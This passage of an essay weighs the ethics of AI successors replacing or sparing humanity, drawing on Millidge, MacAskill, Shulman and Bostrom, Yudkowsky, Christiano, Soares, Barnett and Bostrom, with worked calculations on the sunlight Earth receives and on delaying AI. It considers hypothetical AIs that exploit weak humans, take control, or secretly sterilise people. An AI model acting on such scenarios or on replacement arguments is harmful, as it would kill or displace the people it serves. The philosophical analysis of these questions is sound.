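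OpenAI's Model Spec, as it stood at the end of 2025, focuses more on the people a model serves. OpenAI wants its models to help users and developers without seriously harming them or others. The Model Spec sets standards of character and conduct, such as honesty, but says models should not adopt further goals, such as self-preservation, as ends in themselves.

Both companies want an assistant with something like Anna's honesty and concern for others, but without the large weights she puts on her own welfare and family. This is sensible for an assistant, but it doesn't preserve the whole pattern of human values, since much of human life consists of looking after ourselves and the few people we love most. The documents describe what the companies are aiming for, and a model may turn out differently.

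### Whether competition would produce humanlike values

The values that developers choose might not last if AIs compete for resources. AIs that spend resources on kindness or art could lose to AIs that spend everything on growth. In a talk in December 2025, the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that competition might instead produce values that we would recognise.

His argument starts with the fact that human values came from competition. Groups whose members helped one another did better than isolated individuals, so people evolved affection and friendship. Curiosity and play helped them discover better ways of living. Even anger and envy were useful, because they led people to punish cheats and resist anyone who became too powerful. Many other animals have similar drives. Societies later turned these drives into ideas such as justice, duty and charity, and taught them to each generation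 because they help large groups cooperate. A society of AIs that faced similar problems might arrive at similar solutions.

Millidge also doubts that competition must make everything alike. Plankton compete intensely in an ocean with few obvious niches, yet no single species has replaced the rest. When one species becomes very common, others gain by specialising against it, and its advantage shrinks. This is good evidence that competition can maintain variety, but that variety may not include things humans value, such as friendship.

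The cooperative values also require that no agent be strong enough to ignore all the others combined. Agents must have something to gain from trade, be able to communicate, and remember who cheated them. Their ability to calculate must also be limited. People follow rules such as "don't steal" partly because they can't work out every occasion on which stealing would benefit them. An AI that could do so might cooperate nearly all the time and still have no objection to theft.

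The standard example of such cooperation is a repeated game. Suppose that two agents get 3 each per round if both cooperate and 1 each if both cheat. An agent that cheats a cooperative partner gets 5, and the partner gets 0. After any cheating, both cheat for good. If the chance of another round is always *p*, lasting cooperation is worth 3/(1 − p) on average, while cheating at once is worth 5 + p/(1 − p). Cooperation is at least as good when

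3/(1 − p) ≥ 5 + p/(1 − p),

which simplifies to p ≥ 1/2. Agents that expect to meet again often enough have a selfish reason to be decent.

But this reasoning works only if the victim can retaliate. If humans were so weak that a powerful AI could cheat them in every round and still get 5, it would do better by cheating however long the game went on. The same AI might need to cooperate with other AIs, and might come to value loyalty and fairness among them. Competition could therefore produce values like ours without any concern for us, much as humans developed friendship with each other while hunting mammoths. Concern can spread further than the pressures that created it, as it has when people protect animals that can't help them in return, but the game doesn't guarantee this.

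Millidge lists several ways in which AIs might fail to meet the conditions. Some AIs might become far more powerful than others. They might read each other's minds so well that cheating became impossible, and values that exist to prevent cheating could then fade. Two AIs might merge instead of trading. An AI that wanted only paperclips and one that wanted only staplers would also have less to offer each other than two people with many interests do. His argument makes humanlike values a serious possibility in a world of many AIs, but it offers little reassurance if one AI takes control.

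MacAskill, writing in the same year, is more pessimistic about the result even if recognisable values survive. He defines a good future as one that achieves most of the value it could have had, and argues that this is a narrow target. A society might be rich, free and peaceful and still miss it because of one serious moral mistake.

The two views are easier to reconcile than they seem, because recognising a civilization's values is much easier than building a future close to the best. Suppose that the parts of value multiply, as MacAskill thinks some may, and that there are ten of them, each scored from 0 to 1. A successor that scored 0.9 on all ten would seem very like us, with friendship, fairness and art all nearly as we would want them. Its future would be worth

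0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35,

or about a third of the best possible. At 0.8 on each feature, the figure falls to about 0.11. If value were the average of the features instead, these futures would be worth 0.9 and 0.8. So Millidge could be right that competition leads many kinds of minds to love, play and justice, while MacAskill is right that most of the possible value would still be lost.

The same arithmetic would apply to humans, so we have a reason to be as careful about human plans for the galaxies as about an AI's.

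## Where the two readings recommend different choices

An AI that killed everyone and then built something dull would be bad for humans both as specifiers and as bearers of value, so people can oppose it without asking which role matters. Other choices we might face depend on which role matters, such as whether to make way for successors that would use our resources better, whether it is acceptable for humanity to end if no one is killed, and how long to delay AI to make it safer.

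The contrast is clearest with a *pure pattern view*, which counts only how fully the future realises what humans value, whether or not any particular person lives to see it. This is an extreme position, and Yudkowsky and Soares don't hold it, since they also object to the killing itself. Most people's values also include love for particular people. The table compares the pure pattern view with three other positions.

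| | Pure pattern view | Total utilitarianism | Concern for existing people | Species preservationism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Replace us with more efficient beings** | Yes, if they have humanlike values | Yes, if total welfare rises | No | No |
| **Everyone lives out a good life, but no more humans are born** | Yes, unless the successors fall short | Yes, if total welfare rises | Little objection | No |
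| **Delay AI for ten years** | Yes, if good successors become likelier | Depends on how well unaligned AIs would fare | Only if the risk falls enough | Yes, even for a small fall in risk |

### Successors that get more from the same resources

A mind running on a computer might get far more welfare from the same resources than a human can. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, call such a being a *super-beneficiary*. It wouldn't need housing or medicine, and it might think thousands of times faster than we do, so it would experience many years' worth of life in one calendar year. Its designers could also spare it the boredom and tolerance that reduce human pleasure.

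In one example, the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 months of digital life. If a month is as good for a digital mind as for a human, that energy does 120 times as much good when it runs digital minds.

More generally, suppose that humans produce 1 unit of value from each unit of resources and that successors with humanlike values produce *k*. If humans keep a share *h* of *R* units, the total is

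V = R × [h + k(1 − h)].

Moving one unit of resources from humans to successors changes the total by *k* − 1, so if *k* is greater than 1, the total is highest when humans keep nothing. Someone with a pure pattern view should favour complete replacement at *k* = 1.01 as well as at *k* = 120, even though at *k* = 1.01 eight billion people would be replaced for a 1% improvement.

A being can produce welfare efficiently without efficiently producing what humans value. Shulman and Bostrom imagine digital minds whose only wish is that at least fourteen stars exist, or that someone press a red button once. Some desire theories imply that these minds would be very well off while using almost no resources. But a galaxy full of them would contain no friendship or curiosity, so on a pure pattern view their *k* might be close to zero. Lower upkeep and faster thought are different, because they would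 let the same friendships and sciences exist on fewer resources.

The formula also treats the millionth copy of a mind as no less valuable than the first. If variety is part of the pattern, that might be a reason to keep a few humans, but not to keep everyone.

Total utilitarians can use the same formula with welfare in place of the pattern. Shulman and Bostrom say that, on a simple utilitarian view, we ought to give everything to the super-beneficiaries and let humanity perish once we are no longer useful. They don't recommend this. Someone who cares about existing people would refuse because those people would die, and a species preservationist because humanity would end.

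Refusing is harder once the successors exist, because they then have claims of their own. Shulman and Bostrom discuss the philosopher Nicholas Agar, who argues that if the successors would have the stronger claim to everything we own, we can protect ourselves by never creating them. A person who thinks morality is about making existing people happy, rather than creating more happy people, can accept this argument without being unfair to anyone.

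*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* criticizes the paper for conflating two ways of outweighing a human. One digital mind might have a stronger claim than any human, or a huge number of minds might have weak claims that add up. The difference matters to people who compare claims one at a time. In the energy example, each digital mind would gain a year and the human only a month, so the human loses even if no claims are added up. If the same energy gave a million minds a minute each, someone who compares claims one at a time would side with the human.

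### Sharing with them

Shulman and Bostrom think a compromise could satisfy nearly everyone. They compare three policies: (A) humans get all resources, (B) super-beneficiaries get all resources, and (C) super-beneficiaries get 99.99% and humans get 0.01%. For a total utilitarian, C is about 99.99% as good as B. They suggest that C may be more than 90% as good as A for ordinary humans, because digital minds would make the world so rich that even 0.01% would be far more than people own today.

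The second figure depends on how quickly people run out of uses for wealth. Suppose that every tenfold increase in wealth adds the same benefit, and that policy A would make humanity 10²⁰ times richer, which is 20 tenfold increases. Policy C gives people a ten-thousandth as much wealth, or 16 tenfold increases, so it is 80% as good. On this assumption, C reaches 90% only if A would make humanity 10⁴⁰ times richer. But if extra wealth eventually adds almost no benefit, C could be almost as good as A at much lower levels of wealth. Either way, people give up far less than they gain over the present.

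Making the compromise last is harder. If a government paid everyone the same basic income and digital minds multiplied quickly, the payment would soon fall below what a human needs to live. If the government instead spent the money where it brought the most benefit, it might buy a year of life for a digital mind rather than a day for a human. Digital minds could also outvote humans and rewrite property laws.

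Shulman and Bostrom judge restrictions on digital minds by whether we would accept similar ones among ourselves. If people could copy themselves at will, we would probably make each person share one vote with her copies, and require parents to put up money for the children they created. Similar rules for digital minds wouldn't necessarily be unfair. Shulman and Bostrom also consider designing digital minds that want to protect human privileges, and ask whether this would be any better than engineering children to be obedient. People who see humans only as specifiers may not find this question urgent, but it matters a great deal if digital minds are bearers of value too.

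### The price of Earth's sunlight

Existing people could survive on much less than 0.01% of the Sun's output. Yudkowsky works out the cost of leaving Earth its sunlight in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little*, a post for his research institute. From the Sun, Earth looks like a disc with a radius *r* of about 6.37 million metres, at a distance *d* of about 150 billion metres. The share of sunlight that hits it is the area of the disc divided by the area of a sphere with radius *d*:

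πr² / 4πd² = r² / 4d² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or 4.5 parts in 10 billion. A successor that surrounded the Sun with collectors would give up this share if it left a gap for Earth.

The net cost is slightly lower, because humans would also produce something of value with the light. As a share of everything the successors could produce with the Sun, it is

c = 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ × (1 − 1/k).

At *k* = 120, *c* is about 4.46 × 10⁻¹⁰, and it never exceeds 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ however large *k* becomes. A successor that gives the survival of existing people even a billionth of the total weight in its values will leave the gap.

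That weight has to be a fixed share of the total if it is to protect people however efficient the successors are. Suppose the successor instead multiplies existing people's welfare by *m* and adds it to everyone else's. Each unit of sunlight is then worth *m* if it goes to humans and *k* if it goes to successors, so humans keep their sunlight only if *m* is greater than *k*. Counting existing people a hundred times over wouldn't protect them from beings 120 times as efficient, and a larger multiplier would also fail once someone built successors efficient enough to exceed it.

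These calculations are illustrative, and they omit several things that sparing Earth would require. Collectors inside Earth's orbit would shade Earth unless the gap moved with it. The Sun is also over a hundred times as wide as Earth, so the gap might have to be much wider than Earth, and other collectors would have to catch the light that missed Earth. The collectors would give off waste heat, which could make Earth too hot to live on. Commenters on *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, a LessWrong copy of Yudkowsky's post, add that the successor would have to leave Earth's matter alone, and that using it early might let the successor reach distant stars before the expansion of the universe carried them out of reach. If each year's delay lost a billionth of the reachable stars, waiting about five and a half months would lose the successor as much as giving up Earth's sunlight.

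Yudkowsky argues that a successor AI won't spare us just because doing so would take few of its resources. It would have to want to. The share of the Sun's light that reaches Earth corresponds to $77 of the $170 billion that he says the businessman Bernard Arnault has, and Arnault won't send you $77 just because he can afford it. Keeping people alive could take even less sunlight. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, a tiny fraction of the sunlight that reaches Earth. An AI that cared about us could therefore keep us alive even if it had far less than the solar system's resources.

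One commenter thinks a better comparison is a man whose company made $77 a year before Arnault took it over, and who asks to keep that amount as a pension. His request seems more reasonable because he already had the money. Another commenter objects that humans would be one of many possible claimants. About two billion requests the size of Earth's would use up the Sun's entire output, so a successor needs a reason to grant ours in particular. A third says that humans already exist, unlike most things an AI could make, so the AI has to decide what happens to them. That is a reason to grant our request for someone who cares about existing people, but not for someone with a pure pattern view.

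### Caring a little about whoever already exists

In 2023, Christiano and Soares disagreed about whether an AI would care about us even a little. Soares had argued that AIs won't get cosmopolitan values by default. Christiano didn't dispute that, but he thought Soares was confusing it with the claim that AIs won't care about us at all. In Christiano's view, an AI might not share our values, and so might do little we would admire with the galaxies, but still care slightly about the weak beings already living here.

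Christiano's evidence was human behaviour. We care a little about actual cows getting what they want. If we only liked how cows look, something more cow-shaped might please us better. He thought humanity would spend well over a millionth of its resources on the preferences of existing weak beings, and he saw no good reason to be confident that an AI would spend less than a trillionth.

A millionth of the Sun's output is about 2,200 times what Earth receives, and a billionth is about twice what Earth receives. A trillionth is only about 1/450 of what Earth receives, though still far more than the 800 gigawatts that human bodies use. These figures fit Christiano's remark that an AI with a billionth of its concern for us wouldn't need to kill anyone, whereas at a trillionth it might matter whether the AI stored people's brains and ran them later.

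Soares replied that there are many ways to satisfy a weak being's preferences, and most would turn out badly for us. An AI might grant wishes so literally that only the most careful people survived. It might not know whether a baby should grow up. He also denied that humans have the attitude Christiano described. He said he might pay $5 to give all the fish what they want, but not if he could instead spend it on helping them become creatures that understood friendship.

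That choice comes close to replacing the fish with a better pattern. The improved fish would live in a way we admire more, but it isn't clear that this would be good for the original fish. Christiano answered that most people who wanted to help another species would ask its members what they wanted, and would try something else if the answer was "not that". Soares came to think it somewhat more likely that an AI would keep people around, though he feared it would warp them into something it preferred.

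Another participant expected that, after enough thought, he would have no special concern for those alive in 2022, since other possible minds might seem more deserving. Christiano doubted that reflection would remove 99% of humanity's concern for existing beings. They disagree partly about what human values would become after such reflection. If the participant is right, a successor that perfectly inherited those values might replace us, while a more alien one that cared a little about its neighbours might not.

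Humans are only one example of agents with slight concern for weaker beings, and not an entirely comforting one. People who care about cows still eat them, and Christiano accepts that we kill cows when it helps us achieve other goals. Slight concern protects the weak only when no stronger motive opposes it. Another participant in the exchange also worried that a slightly kind AI might be slightly cruel as well. Still, Christiano's distinction explains how an AI could be a terrible successor to humanity by our standards but tolerable to live alongside.

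### No deaths and no more births

Now suppose that everyone alive has a long and comfortable life, but no more humans are born, and successors gradually inherit the Earth.

This would cost the successors even less than sparing humanity permanently. The Sun will shine for roughly another five billion years. If people need Earth's sunlight for one more century, they need it for 2 parts in 100 million of that time, and the total cost is

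4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ × 2 × 10⁻⁸ = 9 × 10⁻¹⁸,

or nine parts in a billion billion of the Sun's remaining output. Someone with a pure pattern view who wanted to replace us could therefore wait for us to die of old age and lose almost nothing, unless the delay was costly in other ways.

People who care about existing people have only a few grounds to object. Couples who wanted children would be unhappy without them, and an AI that secretly made everyone infertile would wrong those it deceived. The last generation might also find its schools empty and its plans pointless. A woman who has spent her career writing a history of her village may want someone to read it in 200 years. But if people freely chose to have no children, and the successors cared for them in old age and read the history with interest, it is hard to identify anyone whose life has gone badly.

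The humans who would otherwise have been born have no complaint, since they never exist. Shulman and Bostrom note that caring only about existing people has unpopular consequences, such as leaving us no moral reason to limit climate change for future generations. Most people would therefore give future people some moral weight. But on an impartial view, a possible human child has no better claim to exist than a possible successor, so giving future people weight isn't by itself a reason to prefer human ones.

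Species preservationists do have a reason to object to humanity ending, however gently it happens. But a small share of resources could satisfy them, since humanity could continue with a few million people on one continent while successors used everything else. A mixed policy like Shulman and Bostrom's would be more than enough, but it would have to last indefinitely, whereas existing people need protection only for as long as they live.

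On a pure pattern view, the end of humanity is bad only if the successors fall short of the human standard. Let *q* be how well they meet it, from 0 to 1, and suppose that humans score 1. The successors then produce *k* × *q* units of value for every unit that humans would produce, so replacement is an improvement when

k × q > 1.

Suppose that *k* is 120 and that *q* is the product of scores on ten features. Successors that scored 0.7 on each feature would have a *q* of about 0.028 and would produce about 3.4 times as much value as humans. At 0.6 on each, *q* would be about 0.006, and they would produce only 0.73 times as much. If they scored zero on even one feature, they would produce no value, however efficient they were.

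So the pattern view can recommend replacement by beings that are noticeably worse than us by our own standard, if there are enough of them. People would still have reason to reject the first such beings, because they could wait and make better ones. The successors' own welfare is another reason for care. Shulman and Bostrom describe views on which we have strong reasons not to create miserable lives even if we have no duty to create happy ones. On such a view, a peaceful handover to digital minds that suffered would be terrible, even if no human lost anything.

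### Delaying AI

Delaying AI can pit the interests of existing people against those of people who come later, because existing people die during the wait. In 2025, Barnett compared the deaths a pause might cause with those it might prevent. He assumed that AI has a 2% chance of killing everyone and that a ten-year pause would cut this to 1%. He also assumed that each year of the pause, about 68 million people would die whom medical progress from AI would otherwise have saved.

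The pause would then cost 680 million lives, or about 8.3% of the 8.2 billion people alive. Cutting the risk by one percentage point would save 1% of them, or 82 million, on average. To break even, each year of delay has to reduce the risk by

68 million / 8.2 billion ≈ 0.83 percentage points.

To be worthwhile, a ten-year pause would have to reduce the risk by 8.3 percentage points, which is impossible if the risk starts at 2%. Eliminating that risk entirely would justify a pause of at most about 2.4 years.

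The commenter whose earlier figures Barnett had borrowed agreed that pausing would be bad if it reduced the risk by less than about 1% a year and future lives had no value. But he had meant those figures as a cautious lower bound, and he expected a pause to reduce the risk by notably more than 1% a year. He added that he was in his mid-twenties, so waiting was in his own interest. Barnett replied that a 25-year-old American man has about a 4.3% chance of dying before he is 45, and asked whether the commenter had any elderly relatives he cared about.

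Barnett's assumption that AI would save everyone who died during the pause makes delay look very harmful. If AI would instead give each of them only ten more years, a one-year delay would mean 680 million fewer years of life. If the average person has 40 years left without AI and would have 50 with it, extinction would mean 410 billion fewer, so the break-even reduction in extinction risk falls to about 0.17 percentage points per year of delay. Even if AI would save everyone, a ten-year pause that cut the risk from 50% to 25% would save about two billion lives on average, far more than the 680 million people who would die during it. People who think AI is very dangerous can therefore support delay for the sake of those now alive.

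### Bostrom's surgery

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, also considers delay from the point of view of existing people. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. People now have about 40 years left on average, and he supposes that superintelligence could raise this to 1,400 by keeping everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If the choice is between launching now and never launching, a launch with a probability *x* of killing everyone raises life expectancy when

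(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97%.

A critic said that only people willing to kill 97% of humanity to extend the lives of the other 3% would accept this risk. Bostrom replied that the model shows only that taking the risk would raise life expectancy on these assumptions, not that the risk is acceptable. The model also treats 1,400 years of life as 35 times as good as 40. Someone who thought 1,400 years only twice as good would refuse any risk above 50%.

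His next model allows for waiting while safety improves. Let *m₀* be the yearly chance of dying before superintelligence, *m₁* the chance after a successful launch, and *r* the rate at which the risk from AI falls. From Bostrom's formula for the best launch date, one can work out that people should wait until the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

Bostrom takes *m₀* to be 1/40 and *m₁* to be 1/1,400. If the risk halves every ten years, as in Barnett's example, *r* is about 0.069 and the threshold is about 26%. People should then launch at once if the starting risk is Barnett's 2%, but wait nearly ten years if it is 50%.

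But an *m₀* of 1/40 means that 2.5% of people, or about 205 million, die each year. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year. The model spreads deaths evenly over time, whereas most people now alive are young enough to survive a short delay. With Barnett's rate of 0.83%, the threshold falls from 26% to about 10%. The death rate of the present population would rise towards 2.5% as people aged, so Bostrom's assumption is more reasonable for long delays than for short ones.

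In more detailed models, Bostrom assumes that safety research will advance fastest just after a very capable AI exists, when researchers can test the real system. On that assumption, the best plan is often to develop the AI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before using it widely. He also notes that, among people alive today, the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so they should generally prefer an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable.

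In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström describes *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. A commenter on the paper expected people to quote it to support a vague sense that acceleration is desirable, even though it recommends no particular policy. Bostrom replied that he wouldn't defend concern for existing people as the whole of morality, but that it might be one part of a more plausible view. This is a fair defence of the mathematics, but it doesn't justify treating the result as a conclusion about what society should do.

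### Counting those who come later

Suppose that, besides the *N* people now alive, *F* future people will exist if humanity survives. If AI kills everyone, AI successors might make good some of the loss. Let *v* be the value of their civilization as a fraction of the value of the human future it replaces. If *D* people die in each year of delay, the break-even reduction in risk per year is

D / [N + (1 − v) × F].

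Suppose there would be 1,000 future people for each person alive, so that *F* is 8.2 trillion. This is a low estimate if people ever settle other planets. It also doesn't include any loss from starting the long-term future a few years later.

| Value of the AI civilization (*v*) | Reduction in risk that justifies a year's delay |
|---|---|
| Nothing (0) | 0.0008 percentage points |
| 90% of the human future | 0.008 percentage points |
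| Equal to the human future (1) | 0.83 percentage points |

If the successors would be worthless, Barnett's ten-year pause is easily justified, since it cuts the risk by one percentage point and a cut of less than a hundredth of a point would be enough. If they would be as valuable as the humans they replaced, future generations no longer affect the calculation and the pause is unjustified, as before. If *v* rose above 1.001, the gain to the future would outweigh the eight billion deaths, so a total utilitarian would see the takeover as an improvement.

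*v* means something different under each position. For a species preservationist, no AI civilization can replace what is lost, so *v* is close to zero. For a total utilitarian, *v* depends on how much welfare the AIs would have, and Barnett sees no strong reason to expect less than humans would have. On a pure pattern view, *v* depends on how much of the human standard the AIs would inherit. Someone who holds that view wouldn't count the deaths during the delay, so if *v* was below 1, any reduction in risk would justify waiting, apart from the loss from reaching the stars later.

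Bostrom leaves this wider calculation for future work, but notes his 2003 finding that very long delays can be best from an impersonal point of view if they lower existential risk. People who decide when to launch may not take that point of view. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, warns that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even riskier gambles than would be rational for humanity. An ageing head of an AI company might reasonably take a 10% risk to avoid dying of old age, but that would expose everyone else to the same risk.
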